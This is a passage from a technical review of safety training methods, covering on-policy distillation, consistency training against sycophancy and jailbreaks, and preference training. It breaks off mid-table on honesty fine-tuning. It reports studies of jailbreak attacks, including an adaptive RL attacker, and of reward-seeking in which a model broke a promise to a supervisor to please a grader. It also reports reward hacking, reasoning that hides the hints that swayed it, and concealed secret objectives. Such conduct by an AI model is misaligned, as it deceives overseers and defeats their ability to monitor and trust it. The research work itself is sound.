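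Li and colleagues needed text in which the refusal signal stays strong to choose the 50 words, and the ordinary model's own responses did not provide it. When they used those responses for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the list filled up with paragraph breaks. After training, attacks on one benchmark succeeded 75% of the time, up from 1%. Using refusals written by the altered teacher avoided this failure.

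Liu and colleagues got their best results with forward KL as the loss, but it lowered math and coding scores by 0.8 to 4.3 points for Li and colleagues, who prefer reverse KL. The two studies used different teachers, models and selection rules, so neither loss is a safe default.

Updating the teacher during training also has a drawback. In a version of self-distillation that corrected every token, Liu and colleagues replaced the frozen teacher with the current student every 100 steps. Safe handling rose from 83.5% to 91.6%, but average accuracy fell from 60.5% to 55.4%. A gradual update may do less harm. In *PolicyAlign*, the teacher is a slowly moving average of past students, and general ability held up over 50 training steps.

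Replacing the instruction to refuse with general principles does not remove the problem. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) put a safety constitution in the teacher's prompt and trained the student, a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model, on its own rollouts. The student's score on one safety benchmark rose from 68.6% to 99.5%. Its responses also became short and formulaic, and judges rated them more helpful than the original model's only 25% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. The responses shared few words with the constitution, so the student was not copying it. The teacher itself became terse and cautious when given the constitution, and reverse KL pushed the student further in that direction.

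GRPO also trained on fresh rollouts and kept its helpfulness rating at 50.7%, so live sampling was not the cause. Wen and colleagues repair the teacher with off-policy SFT before distillation, and their on-policy stage depends on this step. The SFT data mixes responses that follow the constitution with responses that preserve the model's range of expression.

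## Consistency training against sycophancy and jailbreaks

A model that already behaves well on a simpler version of a prompt can serve as the teacher without an instruction to refuse. Many models answer a factual question correctly but switch to a wrong answer when the user suggests it, which is called sycophancy. Others refuse a direct request for help breaking into an email account but comply when the request is part of a story. Consistency training teaches a model to respond to the manipulated prompt as it would to a clean one without the suggestion or story.

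### Copying the answer to the clean prompt

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced the offline version, known as BCT:

1. Ask the model a question and save its reasoning and answer.
2. Add a misleading hint to the question, such as a user's claim that a particular option is correct.
3. Use SFT to train the model to give the saved response to the question with the hint.

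The saved responses are therefore fixed self-generated data.

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10,000 examples in which the user suggested an answer, mixed with 10,000 ordinary instructions. They measured how much a hint raised the chance of a particular wrong answer. On new questions, training reduced the effect of user-suggested answers from 23 percentage points to 3. For eight kinds of hint not used in training, the average effect fell from 43 points to 27. It was 38 points for a model trained on its own responses to questions without hints.

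This transfer was uneven. The effect of an example with a wrong label fell from 36 points to 10, but the effect of an argument for a wrong answer fell only from 67 to 59. Transfer was also weaker when the training hints all had the same wording, with an average reduction of 20% instead of 37% for new kinds of hint.

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) also applied BCT to jailbreaks. They kept only harmful requests that the model refused when asked directly but answered when the request was put inside a jailbreak prompt. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attack success rate on one benchmark fell from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model also refused more harmless requests that looked dangerous.

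They also compared training on a model's own saved responses with training on responses from older models. Responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo gave worse sycophancy results for every model, except for a tie on one measure for the smallest. The jailbreak results were mixed, and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered more harmless requests after training on Gemini 2.0 Flash's responses than on its own. The gap in ability between GPT-3.5 Turbo and the models trained on its responses was much larger than the gap between the two Gemini models, so its weakness may explain the sycophancy result better than its unfamiliar style does.

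### Scoring the model's own answer

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, replaced the saved responses with on-policy distillation. In their method, OPCT, the student receives the manipulated prompt $\tilde{x}$ and writes a response $y$. The teacher, a frozen copy of the starting model, receives the clean prompt $x$ and scores the student's text. The loss at each token is

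$$\delta_t=\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid \tilde{x},y_{<t})-\log\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

This is the usual token score from on-policy distillation with its sign reversed, so training makes tokens with positive values less likely.

One pair of prompts in the paper asks how inflation affects saving. The correct option is D, and the student's version adds "THE ANSWER IS C." The probabilities below are invented to show how the loss works.

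| Student writes | Student's probability, with the hint | Teacher's probability, without it | $\delta_t$ | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Inflation" as the first word | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | None |
| "C" as the answer | 0.60 | 0.05 | +2.48 | Less likely |
| "D" as the answer | 0.30 | 0.85 | −1.04 | More likely |

The hint sometimes reaches the teacher through the student's response. In another of the paper's examples, the student's reasoning mentions that the user "did research" and is confident of one option. The teacher's input includes this reasoning, so the hint can influence its predictions for the rest of the text.

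### Sycophancy on new questions

For the sycophancy test, Han and colleagues built 14,222 training pairs from 4,998 questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. They tested the models on 6,000 pairs from 2,000 other questions. The table shows how often each model chose the wrong answer that the user suggested. SFT here is the same procedure as BCT.

| Model | Before training | SFT | OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|
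| Qwen3, 8B | 16.5% | 12.9% | 8.6% |
| Nemotron, 30B | 18.8% | 12.0% | 8.9% |
| gpt-oss, 20B | 10.9% | 8.7% | 6.7% |
| Average | 15.4% | 11.2% | 8.1% |

These rates understate the difference, because even without a hint the models chose the same wrong answer about 5.7% of the time on average, both before and after training. The effect of the hint itself therefore fell from 9.7 percentage points to 5.5 with SFT and 2.4 with OPCT.

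SFT also lowered gpt-oss's scores on science, math and instruction-following tests by 15 to 35 points. With OPCT, the scores stayed within about 7 points of their original level.

The methods differed in more than fresh sampling. OPCT also got a score for every token, sampled four responses per pair while SFT used one stored response per question, and updated the model about four times as often. The test covers new questions but not new kinds of hint, so it doesn't show whether OPCT would do better than BCT on the hints that Chua and colleagues held out.

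### Fixed and adaptive jailbreaks

For jailbreaks, Han and colleagues trained on 100 harmful requests, each rewritten as a role-play or fictional scenario, and tested on 100 others. The fixed test used jailbreaks of the same type, all written in advance.

In the adaptive test, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained by reinforcement learning to attack each defended model separately. Its reward was a judge's rating of how fully the target complied. It trained on 15 of the test requests and was then tested on 83 others, with up to 40 attempts at each. The attack succeeded on a request if any attempt worked.

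| Model | Fixed: before | Fixed: BCT | Fixed: OPCT | Adaptive: before | Adaptive: BCT | Adaptive: OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4B | 31.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 95% | 16.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 37.8% | 4.1% | 0.0% | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| gpt-oss, 20B | 36.2% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 94% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The adaptive rates come from the paper's appendix, which lists a confidence interval for every model. They average 9.6% for BCT and 0.4% for OPCT. For BCT, the abstract instead reports an average defense rate of 87%, the introduction reports an attack success rate of 87%, and the results section reports an average attack success rate of 5%. None of these figures matches the appendix, though all of them favor OPCT. The chart of these results also shows BCT as weaker on the two Qwen3 models.

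The fixed test was unlikely to reveal this difference. Suppose each attempt against the 4-billion-parameter model succeeds independently with probability 0.46%. Over 40 attempts, the chance of at least one success is $1-0.9954^{40}\approx 17\%$, close to the observed rate. One attempt at each of 100 requests would usually produce no successes. Real attempts are not independent, and this attacker improves with practice, but repetition alone can expose a weakness that a single attempt misses.

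The tie on gpt-oss is misleading because BCT had badly damaged the model. Its score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fell from 90.6% to 6.8% after BCT, but only to 88.4% after OPCT. Han and colleagues also report much more over-refusal with BCT, and a model in that state resists attacks without having learned to recognize them.

OPCT also substantially reduced some capabilities, despite the paper's title. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's MATH-500 score fell from 80.8% to 59.2% with OPCT and to 57.4% with BCT. Its GPQA-Diamond score fell from 57.1% to 37.9% with OPCT and to 16.7% with BCT. The smaller Qwen3 model kept its math ability under both methods, but its instruction-following score fell from 84.3% to 68.4% with OPCT and to 45.3% with BCT.

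The training settings probably contributed to the gap. BCT used a learning rate ten times as high as OPCT's and trained on the same 100 stored responses five to nine times, while OPCT sampled 1,500 to 14,400 responses, depending on the model. The earlier experiments on forgetting suggest that repeating so few examples can make a model memorize their wording. Irpan and colleagues trained BCT under more favorable settings, with 830 to 1,330 examples, a single pass and a search for the best learning rate.

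Even so, the experiment trains with both methods on the same prompts and compares them on unseen ones, as the compounding-error argument requires. The result favors on-policy data, but Fu and colleagues found no such advantage for live refusals against their iterative attacker. Their stored set may have held up better because it was far larger. Han and colleagues also trained only one attacker per defended model, so their confidence intervals leave out the variation between attackers.

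### Safety facts from unseen domains

The third test used SAGE-Eval, a benchmark of questions with a hidden hazard, such as a request for a snack recipe with whole cherry tomatoes for a 20-month-old. The student's prompt contained only the question, while the teacher's also included the relevant safety fact, in this example that children under two should not eat uncut cherry tomatoes.

The 5,616 training questions covered 54 facts about medicines, older people, chemicals and cybersecurity. The 5,681 test questions covered 50 facts about animals, children and the outdoors. Training did not include the test facts, so any improvement had to come from the model becoming more likely to use what it had already learned or to refuse.

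OPCT did better than SFT on two of the three models tested (an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the smaller Qwen3 model and gpt-oss) and tied on the third. The paper's introduction claims a win on all three, but the abstract and results section both report two. Extra sampling can't explain the advantage, because SFT used three stored responses per question, while OPCT sampled three for Llama and one for the other models. However, OPCT used a learning rate ten times as high as SFT's for Qwen3 and gpt-oss.

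The scoring makes it hard to tell how much the models learned about hazards, because a response passes if it gives a warning, offers a safer alternative or refuses. The companion test on harmless questions counts only one-sentence refusals as failures, so it misses longer ones. Even on that test, Llama's score fell from 0.89 to 0.81 after OPCT.

### New kinds of manipulation

*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split between familiar and unfamiliar tests. Its method, RMCT, uses reinforcement learning to train a model to give the suggested answer equally often with and without the hint. If the model gives that answer 40% of the time with the hint and 5% without, a response that follows the hint receives a reward of $-(0.40-0.05)(1-0.40)=-0.21$, and any other response to the hinted prompt receives $-(0.40-0.05)(0-0.40)=+0.14$.

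They used BCT and RMCT to train a Llama model and gpt-oss to ignore one kind of hint, an argument for a wrong answer, then tested the models on harder questions with that hint and five others. BCT reduced the effect of the trained hint more than RMCT did. On the other five, the two methods did equally well for Llama, but only RMCT reduced the average effect for gpt-oss. In the only test with more than one turn, BCT made gpt-oss more likely to stick with a wrong answer planted earlier in the conversation.

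BCT would therefore have looked like the better method in a test limited to the trained hint. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of where the responses come from, because RMCT scores only the final answer, while BCT trains on every token. RMCT also sampled 16,384 responses to 64 questions, while BCT used 4,096 stored examples, half of them ordinary instructions.

BCT also made the models less likely to mention a hint that had swayed them, including kinds of hints that weren't in the training data. The saved responses never mention a hint, because the model wrote them without seeing one. People who monitor a model's reasoning would therefore have less warning of what influenced it. RMCT mostly avoided this problem, though gpt-oss mentioned the trained hint less often. OPCT may share BCT's weakness, since a teacher that hasn't seen the hint will usually assign a low probability to mentioning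 it.

Offline training can still transfer well. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) used BCT to stop a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model from adopting someone's persona when the prompt contained biographical facts about that person. They trained only on facts about Hitler, but the model also stopped adopting the other 43 personas in the test. BCT on jailbreaks also reduced sycophancy. These results count against the claim by Han and colleagues that SFT tends to memorize the surface of its training data, although Gautam and colleagues had no on-policy version for comparison.

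### When the clean prompt gives a bad answer

Both BCT and OPCT depend on the model behaving well on the clean prompt. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested what happens when it doesn't, by applying consistency training to models fine-tuned to misbehave. BCT raised sycophancy by an average of 10 points, though the effect varied widely between runs. Africa and Mani explain that their models were often sycophantic even on clean prompts, so the saved responses contained the behavior training was meant to remove. Yet BCT reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how people score its work, by 48.5 points.

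OPCT would have the same problem, because a sycophantic teacher gives sycophantic answers a high probability. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the training signal weakens if no available prompt makes the teacher behave well. Irpan and colleagues' filter avoids the problem, but it discards requests on which the model still needs training.

OPCT is also slower. Training the three sycophancy models took about 48 hours with OPCT and about 2.5 hours with SFT, including the time to generate the SFT data. Han and colleagues compared OPCT only with offline consistency training, so they leave open whether it would do better than preference training or reinforcement learning from human feedback. Irpan and colleagues did compare BCT with direct preference optimization, which often stopped at least as many jailbreaks but made the models refuse more harmless requests.

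## Preference training and reinforcement learning from feedback

Consistency training needs a prompt on which the model already behaves well. When no such prompt exists, developers can train the model on judgments, made by people or another model, about which responses are better. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses newly sampled responses, while direct preference optimization (DPO) uses stored ones. Both can start from the same judgments, so comparing their results is a useful test of what fresh sampling adds.

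### Where sampling enters the objectives

Each comparison consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. The usual model of the judge, the Bradley-Terry model, assumes that every response has a hidden reward $r$ and that the judge prefers $y_w$ with probability $\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$.

RLHF first fits a reward model $r_\phi$ that makes the recorded preferences as likely as possible. It then trains the policy to maximize

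$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. The inner average is over the current model's own responses, so training has to keep sampling them. The most common algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), uses each sample for several updates before discarding it.

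DPO avoids both the reward model and the sampling. The best policy for this objective is proportional to $\pi_0\exp(r/\beta)$, so the reward can be written in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt and cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Putting the difference into the model of the judge gives the DPO loss:

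$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

This average is over a stored dataset $\mathcal{D}$, whoever wrote the responses in it.

An invented example shows why that matters. Suppose that a model answers the request for help breaking into an email account in its own compliant style 98% of the time. It gives another model's refusal 1% of the time and another model's compliant answer the remaining 1%. The stored pair contains those last two responses. Training doubles the probability of the refusal to 2% and divides that of the other model's compliant answer by 50, to 0.02%. With $\beta=1$, the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.01, close to its minimum of zero, yet the model still complies about 98% of the time. If the reward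 were 1 for a refusal and 0 for compliance, the average reward in RLHF would be only 0.02, so the failure would be obvious. In a real network, lowering the probability of one compliant answer usually lowers that of similar ones too, but the DPO loss doesn't require it.

Online DPO keeps the DPO loss but replaces the stored pairs. The model writes several responses to each prompt, a reward model ranks them, and the best and worst become the new pair. This would put the model's usual compliance into the training data. But if only 1% of its responses are refusals, a batch of 25 has a 22% chance of containing any. In the other batches, both responses in the pair would be compliant.

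### When good responses are unlikely

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, made an influential early case for training on the model's own current outputs. They compared methods on small artificial problems and two full-scale preference datasets, and separated two features that RLHF combines: sampling from the current model and explicitly lowering the probability of bad responses. DPO has only the second feature, and supervised training on preferred responses, in its usual offline form, has neither.

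Each feature improved results, and their benefits were complementary. Fresh samples helped most when the best responses were unlikely under the starting model, because repeated sampling and scoring could gradually move the model toward them. Offline supervised training could be enough when the starting model already gave good responses a high probability. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the difference to reverse KL, which moves probability onto good responses faster than supervised training.

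A model that usually complies with harmful requests assigns low probability to good responses, so this result favors on-policy safety training. However, moving the model gradually toward good responses requires a score that distinguishes bad responses from slightly less bad ones. A guard model that only labels responses safe or unsafe provides no such signal until the model being trained happens to refuse.

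### Judging may be easier than writing

The reward model learns from the same comparisons that DPO uses, and it labels the new responses, so sampling adds no information about what people prefer, and it is not obvious why fresh samples should help. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that online and offline training have the same solution under ideal conditions.

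The proof is short if entropy, a measure of how varied the responses are, replaces the KL penalty:

1. Any policy $\pi$ can serve as a reward model by giving each response the reward $\log\pi(y\mid x)$.
2. Suppose that the reward models and the policies cover the same set of reward functions. The reward model that best fits the comparisons is then $\log\hat\pi$ for some policy $\hat\pi$, which is also the policy that offline training would choose.
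3. The policy that maximizes expected reward plus entropy is proportional to $\exp(\log\hat\pi)=\hat\pi$. Reinforcement learning therefore returns the same policy.

In practice, offline and online training gave different results. Swamy and colleagues trained small Pythia models to summarize internet posts and used GPT-4o to compare the summaries with human-written ones. They changed only the training pairs, keeping the DPO loss and other settings the same. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports a win rate of 49.7% after offline training and 56.1% after online training with the same number of updates. A second offline pass reached 52.2%, while an online round after the offline one reached 59.3%. The reward model was trained on no additional human judgments.

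Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for the advantage of online training. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the result, though it should have helped if extra samples made optimization easier. An online round still improved the offline model when every response in the comparisons came from the same starting model. If the advantage came from reward models benefiting from more varied data than policies can use, it should have disappeared with such a narrow dataset. Better regularization could not explain the whole gap, since both methods used the same regularizer.

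Their preferred explanation is that judging a response is often simpler than writing one. A neural network can learn a simple function from fewer examples, so a limited set of comparisons may be enough to learn a good judge but not a good writer. Reinforcement learning then looks for a policy that scores well with that judge. Offline training has to choose among all policies, including many that fit the comparisons but aren't optimal for any simple judge.

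Two results fit this account. Reward models ranked unseen summaries more accurately than policies trained on the same comparisons did. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is the simpler task.

The account also predicts that the advantage should vanish when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues first tested this with two-word summaries, where an online round raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. They then replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a human-written reference that the model can't see. Judging by this measure requires knowing the reference, and a model that knew the reference could copy it. The score was 0.354 after offline training and 0.352 after the online round.

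Neither test is decisive. Two-word summaries also leave almost no room for errors to compound, so the compounding-error argument predicts the same result. Swamy and colleagues set that argument aside because a language model cannot delete its mistakes, but the experiments with harmful openings showed that a model can still recover in the text that follows. The ROUGE-L test is more informative because it keeps the normal length. But the learned reward model had no access to the references either, and an inaccurate reward model would remove the benefit of online training under almost any explanation.

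If this account is right, the benefit comes from the judge, and fresh sampling is the way to use what the judge has learned. Fresh sampling would then matter less for plainly harmful requests, where a refusal is about as easy to write as to recognize. It should help more with borderline requests, where a good answer has to be both useful and safe, and with long, multi-step tasks.

### When stored pairs work better

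Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, found that the better source of preference pairs depends on the model. They trained with DPO for two rounds, using either stored pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset or pairs sampled from the current model. The same preference model labeled both kinds. The table shows how many percentage points each model's length-adjusted win rate changed on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness.

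| Model | Initial win rate | Round 1, stored pairs | Round 1, own pairs | Round 2 after stored pairs, stored again | Round 2 after stored pairs, own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 8B | 24.6% | +3.1 | +9.5 | +0.1 | +12.8 |
| Zephyr, 7B | 8.1% | +12.7 | +5.6 | +3.0 | +12.5 |
| Phi-2, 2.7B | 5.8% | +0.2 | −1.6 | +0.5 | −1.1 |

In the first round, on-policy pairs were three times as effective as stored pairs for Llama-3 but 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr. After one round of training on stored pairs, Zephyr also gained more from on-policy pairs, about four times as much as from stored ones.

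Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. In the "preference injection" stage, the model hasn't yet learned what the judge prefers and rarely produces a good response, so it needs varied examples. In the "preference fine-tuning" stage, it has learned the general preference and benefits more from high-quality responses.

To separate the effects of these properties from the effect of which model wrote the pairs, they trained Zephyr on pairs sampled from Llama-3, which were off-policy for Zephyr and had less variety but higher quality than the stored pairs. In the first round, Llama-3's pairs raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points, close to the 5.6 points from Zephyr's own pairs. In a second round, after a first on stored pairs, Llama-3's pairs raised it by 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for more stored pairs and 12.5 for Zephyr's own. Much of the apparent benefit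 of on-policy data can therefore come from quality. Zephyr's own pairs still did best in the second round, although their advantage over Llama-3's pairs disappeared when win rates were not adjusted for length.

Sun and colleagues also propose a test for choosing between the two sources. The preference model compares the current model's responses with the stored ones for each prompt. If the current model's responses win more than half the time, it should train on them. They won 62% of comparisons for Llama-3, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2, which matches the first-round results.

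The rule has exceptions. After a first round on its own pairs, Zephyr scored 58% but gained more from stored pairs. With a different loss, SLiC-HF, Llama-3 scored 66% after a round on stored pairs. After it then trained on its own pairs, its win rate was 12.7%, about half what it was before any training.

This seems to contradict Tajwar and colleagues, who found fresh samples most useful when good responses are unlikely. The results may differ because of which model wrote the stored pairs. If the pairs come from the starting model, which Tajwar and colleagues describe as typical, they also contain few good responses, and only further sampling can reach better ones. If they come from other models, they can include good responses that the model being trained would almost never produce. For safety training, this suggests training a very compliant model on refusals from other sources first, then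 switching to its own responses once it refuses fairly often, though none of these experiments measured safety.

### Whether SFT only memorizes

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu et al., 2025) makes a broader case for on-policy training. Chu and colleagues trained models on tasks such as an arithmetic card game, then changed rules such as the values of the face cards. Reinforcement learning improved performance under the new rules, while SFT made it worse.

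*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) replies that SFT can also generalize, depending on how long training lasts, what the data contain and how capable the model is. When models trained on long worked solutions, their performance in other subjects first fell, then rose above its original level. An experiment that stops early would therefore underestimate how well SFT generalizes. Training on checked solutions consistently improved performance in other subjects, while training on low-quality ones broadly reduced it. Stronger models learned general procedures, such as going back to correct an error, even from a simple arithmetic game, while weaker ones only copied the length of the solutions.

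The reply's defense of SFT does not extend to safety, which got worse as reasoning improved. The same training can therefore generalize well in one respect and badly in another. If weakened refusals are a form of forgetting, reinforcement learning still has an advantage because it tends to change the model less, even if SFT transfers reasoning just as well.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, locate part of the problem in the SFT loss. The SFT gradient for a single example response $y^*$ can be written as a reinforcement learning gradient:

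$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

The implied reward is zero for every response except $y^*$, and it grows without limit as $y^*$ becomes less likely, so SFT pushes hardest toward text the model is least likely to write. Wu and colleagues cancel this effect by multiplying each token's loss by the token's probability. The change improved generalization in math, coding and tasks with images, without sampling new responses.

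This correction could be a poor fit for safety training. If a model begins a refusal with "I" only 1% of the time, the correction reduces the weight on that token to one-hundredth of its original value, even though this is where the model most needs to change. A large update toward unfamiliar text is harmful when the text differs only in style, but sometimes the difference is the behavior that developers want to teach.

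### Safety on unfamiliar requests

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) directly compare preference methods on safety. They took a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that had learned to follow instructions but had no safety training, and trained it on a mixture of ordinary and safety-related preference data. PPO sampled fresh responses and scored them with a reward model fitted to the same data. DPO and two related methods, KTO and ORPO, trained directly on the stored responses.

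The table shows how often each model gave inappropriate or dangerous information in response to harmful requests. The first set of test requests comes from the same dataset as the safety training, and the other two come from different datasets.

| Method | Same dataset | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| Best of 16 responses from the starting model | 8.0% | 45.3% | 73.9% |
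| ORPO (stored responses) | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |
| KTO (stored responses) | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| DPO (stored responses) | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |
| PPO (fresh responses) | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |

DPO did better than PPO on two of the three sets and almost as well on the third, so offline training can generalize to new harmful requests. The choice of offline method mattered far more than the choice between DPO and PPO. ORPO and KTO looked reasonably safe on familiar requests but were much less safe on DataAdvisor. Janiak and colleagues suggest that ORPO generalizes poorly because its loss includes the ordinary SFT loss.

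The second row of the table uses the same reward model as PPO, but only to choose among the starting model's responses. If each response to a DataAdvisor request independently had an 8.7% chance of being safe, at least one of 16 would be safe about 77% of the time, but the chosen response was safe only 26% of the time. The reward model probably scored safe answers above unsafe ones, since PPO reached a 2.0% failure rate with it. The starting model must therefore have given almost no safe answers to many of the requests. PPO training generalized to requests for which the starting model would have produced no safe response to select.

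The comparison is limited because these results come from one older model and the harmful requests were not jailbreaks. The starting model also never saw safety demonstrations, so its poor results don't show how well SFT on refusals works. At the same sampling temperature, the model refused at most 2.2% of harmless requests after DPO and at most 5.2% after PPO, but these requests were ordinary instructions, not ones that merely sounded dangerous.

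### Learning to satisfy the grader

Training on fresh samples reinforces whatever the scorer rewards, including its mistakes. Suppose 25 responses are equally good and the reward model's score for each has an independent, normally distributed error. The highest score will then be too high by about two standard deviations on average, and online DPO will treat that response as the best. A stored pair can also have the wrong label, but its responses were not selected for high scores from the reward model. The KL penalty in RLHF limits how far the policy can exploit such errors.

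A capable model may also learn that a grader exists and aim for its approval. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Ordinary tests can't detect it as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In an example from the blog version, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a user asked for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

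To measure the tendency, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents said that the grader rewarded one coding style and that users preferred another, and for the other copy they said the reverse. The measure is

$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{users want not-}f)-\text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants not-}f,\ \text{users want } f)$$

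where $\text{rate}_f$ is how often the model uses style $f$. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The documents described only preferences, never a model acting on them, so the model could not simply copy the behavior. In other runs, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law took the place of users.

They applied this to four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models sided with the grader more as training went on, whichever party the grader conflicted with. When the conflict was between two other parties, the gap changed comparatively little, so later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to the documents.

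The tendency also affected honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found it needed the tool to finish the task. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
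| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The 87% was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it saw any documents, so believing that the grader rewarded finishing did not make the model much less honest, whereas believing that it rewarded honesty made the model far more honest. The model's good behavior depended on what it thought would earn a reward. A second test that pressured the model to falsify reports showed the same pattern.

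Models that had learned to cheat on coding tests also had larger gaps. On one style choice, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for a gpt-oss model and from 2 to 15 for a Kimi model. This supports the measure, because Højmark and colleagues had not trained either cheating model.

The evidence for an increase during training comes from a single run, mostly on short coding tasks, and the increase was weaker or uncertain on some of them. The study had no comparison model trained by SFT on similar tasks, so it doesn't show that fresh sampling caused the change. Rewards from a grader are a more likely cause than sampling alone, since on-policy distillation also uses fresh responses but scores them with a teacher model's probabilities.

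In safety training, the risk is that a model learns to refuse when it believes a guard model is scoring it. On a benchmark scored by that guard model, it would look the same as a model that had learned to avoid causing harm. Using a different judge for the final test would reveal errors specific to one guard model, but not a general habit of pleasing graders. To detect that habit, evaluators would need to change what the model believes about the grader, or test it when it has reason to believe nobody is grading.

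## Honesty training in which off-policy mistakes worked better

A model that behaves well only when it expects to be graded can pass most ordinary tests, so evaluators would learn more if it answered honestly when asked about its goals. The clearest case of off-policy data generalizing better than on-policy data comes from experiments on training this kind of honesty.

### Self-report fine-tuning

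*Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) introduced self-report fine-tuning. In each training example, a user asks a factual question and the model answers correctly or incorrectly. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. For instance, after wrongly answering "Apoptosis" to a question about cells that die from injury, the model admits that it was not telling the truth.

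Each of the dataset's 385 high-school-level questions appeared once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, for 770 examples. SFT trained GPT-4.1 on both of its turns in each conversation, so the model learned to give wrong answers as well as to admit them.

The tests were much longer tasks, of 20 to 150 turns, in which the system prompt gave the model an objective and told it to keep this secret. In one task, the model arranged flights for visitors while favoring an expensive airline. When the fine-tuned model was asked directly about its objective, its admissions had an F1 score of 0.98, which combines the share of secret objectives it admitted with the share of its admissions that were true. The untrained model scored 0. Under further questioning, the fine-tuned model revealed 28–100% of the objective's details, depending on the task, while the untrained model revealed none.

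Some of this may be disobedience rather than honesty, since the order to keep the secret came from the system prompt. After training, the model followed a system prompt over a conflicting user request 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues think this contributed to the result but was not the main cause. Another drawback of the training was that the model gave false answers to 39% of new questions similar to those in its training data.

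### Changing only the source of the mistake

In 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tried to prevent the loss of factual accuracy by training on mistakes that GPT-4.1 already made. They sampled ten answers to each question in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and kept the questions that the model got right 40–80% of the time. The on-policy dataset used a wrong answer that the model gave in those ten attempts, while the off-policy dataset used a wrong option that it never chose. Both datasets had the same questions and conversation wording.

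The multiple-choice version of each dataset had 1,188 examples from 594 questions, and the free-form version had 976 examples from 488 questions. Chaurasia and colleagues trained a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each dataset, with the same settings.

One test used 100 new MMLU-Pro questions. The researchers inserted a right or wrong answer as if the model had given it, and used the system prompt to instruct the model to argue for the answer and conceal any mistake. They measured discrimination, the confession rate after wrong answers minus the rate after right ones, so a model that confesses to everything scores zero. The table also shows how often each model gave wrong answers to factual questions that the untrained model had answered correctly.

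| Training | Discrimination under pressure to conceal | Known questions answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
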